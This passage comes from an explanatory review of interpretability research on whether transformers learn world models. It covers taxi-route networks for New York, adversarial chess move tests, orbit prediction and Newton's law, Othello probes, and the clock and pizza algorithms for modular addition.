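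distinction precision = the share of *M* that is really legal after the first route only.

A network that allowed "East, East" at both corners would lose recall, and one that invented a difference between them would lose precision.

| Training routes | Position read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
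| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on all three measures. The network trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but it failed half the compression tests. (By the same measure, Othello-GPT scored 0.98 when trained on random games and 0 when trained on championship games.)

The compression test is very strict because it requires many predictions to be consistent at once. Thirty continuations of 80 turns contain 2,400 predictions, so if each had an independent 0.03% chance of failing, more than half of the pairs would fail. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%.

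The results also depend on the 1% threshold. At 0.01%, the same network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall, which is not far from a coherent map. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network then accepted nearly everything. The researchers conclude that none of the networks has a coherent map at any threshold. That is convincing for the two trained on shortest paths, whose distinction scores stayed below 0.5 at every threshold, but less so for the one trained on random walks.

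### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections in place and had each network generate 6,400 rides. Their program drew the real streets that each ride followed. If a turn was illegal, it added a false street, choosing the one that made as much of the remaining ride legal as possible.

The map from the random-walk network contained streets that would have to pass over other streets and streets with physically impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and changed turns at random, at the same error rate as the network. These rides produced a much cleaner map, so the network's errors were not just isolated mistakes. But the network could still have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position on it, since one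 such error could spoil several later turns.

The detour test is closer to a conflict test. On an ordinary ride, a network can choose the right turns by continuing a familiar sequence or by tracking the taxi's position. A detour separates these two methods, because the taxi ends up somewhere the familiar sequence would not have taken it. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination, and counted the rides that were still valid:

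| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, least likely legal turn | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Replacing one turn in a hundred ruined nearly a third of the shortest-path network's rides. The random-walk network tolerated far more replacements, which is hard to explain if it had no usable map. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless describe the networks as "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

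### Finding and moving the taxi's position

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 48 layers. They computed a direction in the network's activations for each intersection by averaging the activations over training rides that passed through it and subtracting the average over all intersections. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

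At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, on rides left out of the averages. The researchers also edited this information to find out whether the network uses it.

The edit begins with a taxi one turn from its destination. The researchers subtract the direction for its current intersection and add the direction for another intersection that is also one turn from the destination but requires a different turn. If the network uses the represented position, it should now choose the correct turn for the new intersection. In 200 test scenes it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions for random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the intersections the researchers could test.

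A map must record how places connect as well as the places themselves. The researchers trained one probe for each compass direction to predict where that turn would lead. The probes chose the right intersection from 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time, even at starting intersections they had not been trained on. In a second test, the researchers inserted the internal direction representing one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of streets. The evidence for the streets is good but somewhat weaker than the evidence for the intersections.

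The network appears to track the taxi by updating a recent position, much as a person following a map would, rather than recalculating from the full list of turns each time. When the researchers erased the positions stored at earlier points in the ride, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept only the last six stored positions, accuracy was 91.7%.

The model also has a "goal compass", a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel roughly that way, with a typical error of 18°. When the compass was removed, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but on the longest trips the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model therefore uses partly separate mechanisms to choose legal turns and to choose useful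 ones, and a single score for successful rides would not distinguish between them.

### How overlapping signals cause illegal turns

The network's activations have 1,600 dimensions, and nearly all the variation between intersections lies in 244 of them. That is too few for 4,516 perpendicular directions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A strong signal for one intersection also partly activates the signals for others.

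The researchers found that an intersection's direction is on average about 48° from that of its nearest neighbour, so roughly two-thirds of its signal also registers for that neighbour. To use invented strengths as an example, suppose the signal for the true position is 300. The neighbour then registers 200, and stray activity must favour it by more than 100 to make it the stronger of the two. If the true signal weakens to 150, the neighbour registers 100, and stray activity need only favour it by more than 50. A weaker signal and more stray activity therefore both make the neighbour more likely to register more strongly than the true position.

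Most such mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. This kind of grouping, which some researchers treat as a weakness, here gives the network a chance to recover using its record of recent positions.

The rides used to reconstruct the map typically had destinations 32 turns from the start, compared with 9 in training. Because random walks wander, some of these taxis were still far from their destinations after 60 turns. Situations at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the destination made up 0.1% of training-type rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but 57% of the illegal turns happened in them. In these situations the position signal became much weaker, while interference grew with the length of the ride.

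Overall, 8.5% of the test rides included an illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues sorted these failures into four main types and tested the explanation by removing the interfering position signals just before each illegal turn:

| Type | What happens inside the network | Share of failures | Reduction in the probability of illegal turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | An overlapping wrong intersection has the strongest signal, and its legal turns differ | 25% | 80% |
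| Silent slip | The true intersection has the strongest signal, but wrong ones still promote an illegal turn | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | The true signal is very weak, and the strongest wrong intersection barely overlaps with it | 29% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | Late in a ride, a signal to stop appears while interference is high | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining failures occurred when random sampling picked a turn to which the network had given almost no probability. The boundaries between the types depend partly on the researchers' choices, such as the overlap cutoff that separates fatal slips from full corruption. The effect of removing interference doesn't depend on those boundaries, and it was large for every type.

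In a give-up slip, suppressing only the stop signal made the network less likely to stop but hardly changed the probability of an illegal turn, so the signal is not the main cause of the turn.

### The compression test and the repair

Beckmann and colleagues checked whether the network treats one intersection as two different places, as a failed compression test seems to show. They read the taxi's position at the end of both routes in 146 pairs. The position was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

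They then kept the routes the same and moved only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to four turns away and 0.17 for those more than 60 turns away, although the network still represented the shared intersection correctly at the end of both routes. Over the same range, illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The low scores therefore mostly reflected mistakes later in a long ride, not a failure to recognise that the two routes had met.

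A high compression score can also mislead. Very early in training, another network scored 0.40 on compression when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. A network can produce the same wrong continuations for two routes, so the score means little unless the network is also fairly good at the task.

Detours caused a similar problem. A single forced turn did not noticeably disturb the position signal, but repeated forced turns kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time and produced routes that were very unlikely in training.

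If the map is sound and the position signal is the problem, strengthening that signal should help. After every turn, the researchers added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 and ran all three tests again:

| Test | Original network | With the position signal reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
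| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. It also required the researchers to work out the taxi's true position from the real map and supply it at every step. The result shows that the network can usually choose legal turns when given a clear position signal, which it could not do with an incoherent map. Whether the network could produce that signal reliably by itself remains unknown, and the remaining failures may have other causes.

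### Maps learned from random walks and shortest paths

The reply applies much less to the other two networks. On the same measure, the random-walk network scored 99.6%, the shortest-path network 12.7%, and the one trained with traffic 17.1%. For most intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could not recover the correct set of legal turns from the latter two networks' representations. But both had a working goal compass, so they seem to have learned which way to head without learning an accurate map.

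The 12.7% is much lower than the 91% that a linear probe achieved on the same network, partly because the lower figure counts only intersections that the method reads correctly at least 90% of the time. The choice of method also affects accuracy. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path network, a linear probe read the position correctly 92% of the time and the averaging method 54%. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi, the network made the correct turn only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averaging method. The activations therefore contain the position, but neither method found a representation that reliably controls the next turn.

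Later training experiments support the original conclusion about shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on such paths. It produced valid routes 99.3% of the time but scored 0.108 for compression, and 1% detours reduced its success to 69%. They then trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and to keep those predictions close to the internal states along the real route. The best result was still poor, at 0.143 for compression and 73% with detours.

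Random walks probably work better because they approach and leave each intersection in many different ways, while shortest paths use a much narrower set of routes. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the network trained on shortest paths with traffic was the same size as the random-walk network and processed more training text, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion.

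Longer training also seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With 75% random detours, an ordinary network completed 85% of its rides, and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. Teoh and colleagues report compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for these networks, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 and 0.56 for the same pair with the original test program, so compression scores from different papers are hard to compare.

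The disagreement about the random-walk network is partly about definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the map only if, after every possible route, it accepts all the legal continuations and no others. The random-walk network doesn't meet that definition, whatever it represents internally. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network represents the streets and uses that representation, and there is strong evidence that it does. This evidence contradicts only the inference, drawn from the network's strange routes, that its internal map is incoherent.

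The original warning still holds for someone following the directions, because one in twelve long rides includes a street that doesn't exist. The diagnosis matters more to someone trying to improve the network. A bad map would call for a different way of learning the streets, while a weak position signal might be fixed just by training the network more on long rides with distant destinations, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

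### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

Detour tests can also underestimate how often a network fails, because the detours are not aimed at its weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, designed a more direct attack for networks that predict chess moves. Their program plays white against the network. Before each move, the program checks every legal option and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the network plays an illegal move.

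They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample disproves soundness, and the test needs no probability threshold, unlike the compression measure. None of their 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary positions.

How white chose its moves made a large difference. These are the results for a network trained in the usual way on ten million random games, over 1,000 different openings:

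| White chooses the legal move that | Games in which the network broke the rules |
|---|---|
| a random draw selects | 67.3% |
| the network considers least likely (the detour rule) | 51.6% |
| makes a board probe most inaccurate | 54.1% |
| makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

In about half of the games in which the strongest attack succeeded, the network failed by wrongly declaring the game over, not by making an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity count this as breaking the rules, which is reasonable, but it may have a different cause from moving a piece that isn't there. Many of the networks also became unreliable soon after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, so some failures are due more to unfamiliar game length than to unfamiliar positions.

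Networks trained on games between people seemed less vulnerable to attack at first. Against one trained on 16 million such games, the strongest attack succeeded in only about 38% of games. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. The network had seemed sound partly because the games stayed close to the kind that people play. The taxi network also had trouble with rides unlike its training data, though this doesn't show that the cause is the same.

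The chess study also tested whether the networks use the board that linear probes read from their activations. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that most of the networks do not. The attack on the probe made its reading of the board much less accurate but caused fewer rule violations than random moves did. When this attack led networks trained on large datasets to choose an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. The probe often had enough of the position right to rule the move out.

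In another experiment, they trained networks to both predict moves and report the board. Doing this with ten million random games made the board readings almost perfect, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games. So a network can have an accurate board in its activations and still predict illegal moves.

This evidence does not rule out that the networks use a board in earlier layers. The probes read only the last layer, where a network has mostly finished preparing its next move. In the random-walk taxi network, the position was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48 and easiest to change at layer 11. The chess researchers also found that the directions the probe used were nearly perpendicular to those that affected the next move. But any two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and an earlier layer could have used the board to choose the move.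 The chess study did not include the more direct test of editing the board in the middle layers, though others made similar edits to Othello-GPT and the taxi network.

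## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The taxi and chess tests used the task each network was trained on. Another kind of test gives a trained network a new task, with so few examples that many rules fit them, and checks which rule the network applies to other inputs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others when several fit the examples.

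Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that can predict orbits as well as Kepler has also learned something like Newton's law.

### Two scores for a new task

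A network organised around the true state of its subject should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state, and should be able to treat them differently if they don't. To test this, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled inputs, which means training it a little further. They then record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat the process with new labels and a fresh copy of the network. The two scores are

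respecting state = the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction,

distinguishing state = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right, step left or stay. "Right" and "Right, Stay" both lead to position 2, while "Right, Right" and "Right, Stay, Right" both lead to position 3. Three imaginary networks see the labels for "Right" and "Right, Right" and predict all four. The table shows their predictions when position 2 has the label 0 and position 3 the label 1, with scores averaged over all four ways of labelling the two positions:

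| Rule the network extends | Right | Right, Stay | Right, Right | Right, Stay, Right | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, same label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Label of the known list closest in length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first network can't score above 0.5 for distinguishing, because random labels give both positions the same label half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is the best possible. Both scores are necessary because a network can respect state perfectly by ignoring its input, as the last network does.

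### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer with 109 million parameters could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

The network was very accurate on new solar systems. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

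In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. Because the answers were numbers, not labels, they measured how similar the network's predictions *m* for two inputs *x* and *x*′ were by

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = − the average over tasks of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)]².

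They compared this with the same quantity for a simple program given the true state, and the two matched poorly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Five formulas for gravity

The next task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives its strength as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the star's mass, *r* the distance between them and *G* a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A comparison program that found the two labelled points with the most similar true state did well, so the examples contained enough information.

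In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They also supplied two true values for each test system, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work it out from the positions.

They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to five random samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies:

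| Sample | Formula recovered, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the comparison program's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample.

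That is good evidence that the network didn't extend Newton's law to new cases, but weaker evidence that it learned several different laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no short formula, the search may return a different poor fit each time. If the masses are in units of the sun's mass, as in the training data, *m*₁ is at most 0.001 and the second formula is nearly constant.

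The result did not depend on planets being much lighter than their star. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also led to a wrong formula, *m*₁ / exp(*r*), when tested on orbits for which it had already seen two answers.

The researchers gave a smaller version of the problem to three general language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all since superseded. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training data certainly included Newton's law. The recovered formulas were simpler than the orbit network's, possibly because the test used only five solar systems.

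The language models had to recognise an unnamed quantity and then write out 450 values, so some of their errors may have nothing to do with physics. In the published example, the planet is only about 5% closer to the sun at the last position than at the first. Many formulas would fit ten values from such an orbit, so the values alone would give a model little reason to choose the law of gravity over another formula.

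### Whether fine-tuning hides what the network knows

Fine-tuning changes the network that the researcher is trying to examine. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data:

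| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly altered the later layers. In the units that changed most, the best correlation with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, though a drop of that size looks more like weakening. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass.

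This explanation fits the solar system test, where every planet orbits our sun. It is less convincing for the five formulas, which Vafa and colleagues say came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars had different masses. The probe's training set of 10,000 orbits was also more varied than the narrow data Internò and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the network.

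Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained other networks to simulate a supernova, but the networks simulated it poorly. A linear probe for the energy was wrong by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently by teaching the network something it had not learned.

The evidence that the orbit network contains Newton's law itself is weak. The best formula recovered from the linear probe includes a term proportional to 1/*r*², but it also needs a sine term to fit the rest. A simpler candidate, 1 / (1/*r* + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

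There is a more basic reason for caution about probing for force. When the time step Δ*t* is short, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

For a given planet, the force is this acceleration multiplied by a constant. A network that accurately predicts the next position and retains the last two therefore has nearly everything needed to compute the force as a weighted sum. The task almost requires the network to have such a signal, so the signal would barely count as emergent by Li and colleagues' definition. Internò and colleagues also didn't steer the signal to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

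### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to how it was trained. They first examined the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In the published network, the best linear direction accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinate, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps in the learned positions. A network with such a poor map of space would have difficulty computing distances, and even more difficulty computing forces.

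In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when the network predicted many steps in a row, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, and the networks became more accurate than those using bins.

The networks still didn't represent forces precisely, until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions each one could use. They report how well linear probes recovered two sets of quantities, where a score of 1 is perfect:

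| Past positions available | Force | Size and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two, it can't fit an ellipse this way and seems to compute the force instead. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, even though it seemed to rely on the ellipse rather than Newton's law.

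This helps explain the original failure. The planets in Vafa and colleagues' simulation did not affect one another, so they moved in exact ellipses. An ellipse and a force law both fit such data perfectly, much as two grammar rules fitted the ambiguous training questions, so only the network's design could favour the force law.

But Liu and colleagues' solution depends on a simpler problem, in which the star always has the same mass and two positions determine the next one. In the original data, the star's mass varies, so a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls. The rough formula for acceleration also applies here. A network that correctly predicts the third position from only two has to compute something very close to the force, so the 0.999 is less surprising than it looks. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test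 with a new task, so it's unclear whether their network would extend Newton's law from a few examples.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to networks trained on Othello. These networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew one with some discs wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

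This suggested that the networks group together boards that allow the same moves. To check, the researchers separated pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing the boards was 0.46 when they did and 0.63 when they didn't. Four other types of network showed the same gap. This gap fits the earlier finding that Othello networks represent a square less reliably when it doesn't affect the next move. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways, and 0.63 is still far from 1, so grouping by legal moves can explain only part of the low scores.

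The Othello scores are also hard to reconcile with the networks' performance on other tasks. A transformer with no Othello training before fine-tuning matched the Othello-trained one at respecting state (0.71) and did better at distinguishing it (0.84). Yet at identifying which player had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer reached 96% and the other 75%. Vafa and colleagues report that their scores correlate with success on such tasks, but here the probe did not detect the large benefit of prior training. The probe used random labels and only the first ten moves of a game, so it may measure something narrower than the ability to use the board.

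Beckmann and colleagues found that a network can group states by their legal moves and still tell them apart. Their taxi network has an accurate map, yet its intersections fall into 104 groups with the same legal turns, and 91% of intersections have a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Fine-tuning such a network on a few labels would probably spread those labels to other intersections in the same group and produce a low score for distinguishing state. That result would show which intersections the network treats as similar, but not that it can't tell them apart. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the Othello scores.

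### Tests that could decide

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the results, because a network can represent the force and still fail to use it when learning a new task. That failure matters to anyone adapting a network to new problems, whatever its cause. To find the cause, researchers could train a linear probe and fine-tune the whole network on the same few force labels. If the probe predicted the force correctly in new cases and the fine-tuned network did not, the fault would lie with fine-tuning. If both failed, the force might be present but too hard to find from so few examples.

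Steering would show whether the network uses its force signal to predict orbits. Researchers could change the signal at one point in an orbit and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

Conflict inputs could distinguish a network that fits an ellipse from one that applies a force law. If something knocks a planet off course halfway through the sequence, a network applying the force law can predict the new path using only the positions after the knock, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history will get it wrong. This test has the same weakness as the taxi detours, since a network trained only on undisturbed orbits might fail for reasons other than fitting an ellipse.

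The choice of orbits also affects whether the data can distinguish one force law from another. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance. If the two are equally strong at one distance, a planet circling at that distance moves identically under both. At twice that distance, the second force is eight times as strong as gravity, so releasing a planet there would immediately distinguish them. No method of examining a network can show that it learned the right law from data that fit both.

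After fine-tuning on ten labelled examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.36 for distinguishing boards. With 500 examples, that score rose to 0.85, but its score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The transformer can therefore learn to separate more of the boards, but fine-tuning may have created these distinctions instead of revealing ones it already had. Training a linear probe on the unchanged network to separate boards with the same legal moves would show whether the distinctions were already there.

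## Two algorithms for addition that give the same answers

An ellipse and a force law predict different paths for a planet knocked off course, so that case can distinguish them. The document rules always agreed in training, but they gave different answers once the researchers edited the documents. Some tasks, such as modular addition, have no such conflict input. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the hours start again after 12. In general, the sum of *a* and *b* modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*.

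In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and if a network answers all of them correctly, a conflict test can't show which algorithm it uses. Yet the researchers found two different algorithms in their networks.

### Adding angles by multiplication

Both algorithms place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The position of *a* is

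*E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), with *w* = 2π*k*/*p*,

where *k* is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers. When *k* is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours. When *k* is 2, each number is two places further round than the one before.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the angles of *a* and *b*. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

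cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. Attention makes this possible, because it scales the information from one position by an amount computed from others. The network then compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer *c*, which gives the score

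cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

### Averaging two points

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, so that it could not multiply. This network takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*:

(*E*ₐ + *E*_b) / 2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

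The second factor is a point on the circle at half the angle of *a* + *b*. The first factor moves that point towards the centre, so the midpoint is at distance |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer corresponds to two thin, opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to determine which slices the midpoint is in.

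Doubling the angle makes the two opposite slices coincide. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for a network whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, since two such units can compute |*x*| between them. The final score is roughly

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

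This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on *c*. The factor can't change which candidate scores highest unless it is zero, and it is never zero when *p* is odd. (On a twelve-hour clock it is zero for 1 and 7, 2 and 8, or 3 and 9, whose midpoints all lie at the centre.) On paper, then, the two algorithms give the same answer to all 3,481 questions, but not with the same confidence. These are the values for *p* = 59 and *k* = 1:

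| | *a* = *b* | *a* − *b* = 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the averaged vector | 1 | 0.027 |
| Clock: lead of the right answer over the nearest wrong one | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Pizza: lead of the right answer over the nearest wrong one | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

With a lead of 0.00015, very little noise is enough to produce a wrong answer.

### Telling the algorithms apart

The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*. A difference of 29 gives a length of 0.027 when *k* is 1, but 0.999 when *k* is 2. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

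Removing circles also makes the two algorithms conflict, which no input could do. With one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy drops to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, as its formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy does not depend on the difference.

Two other measurements work on the complete networks:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
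| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |

Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the score's spread across all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mostly on this difference, which suggests the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetry compares the effects of slightly moving *a*'s position and slightly moving *b*'s. The effects are the same if only the midpoint matters, but usually differ if the network multiplies the two positions together.

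The researchers also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent evidence that the network used the clock algorithm.

As the researchers increased the strength of attention from one design's level to the other's, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so other solutions exist too.

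Even the explanation of the pizza algorithm is incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

### Whether these are two algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) interpret the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders from several small divisions can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together narrow it to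 a single candidate. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of *p* in both kinds of network.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) study all the units that belong to one circle as a group. They conclude that the two designs have geometrically equivalent representations and use the same algorithm.

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. Two programs can carry out the same search but store their data differently, and whether they count as one algorithm depends on the purpose of the description. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description, because the clock and pizza algorithms fail on different sums.

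### Many circuits in one network

Zhong and colleagues mostly compared different networks, but several explanations can also fit a single network. In this research, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that does a task by itself.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every circuit. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs.

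The network had two hidden layers of three units each. When the researchers ran each circuit alone, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with the units feeding into it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

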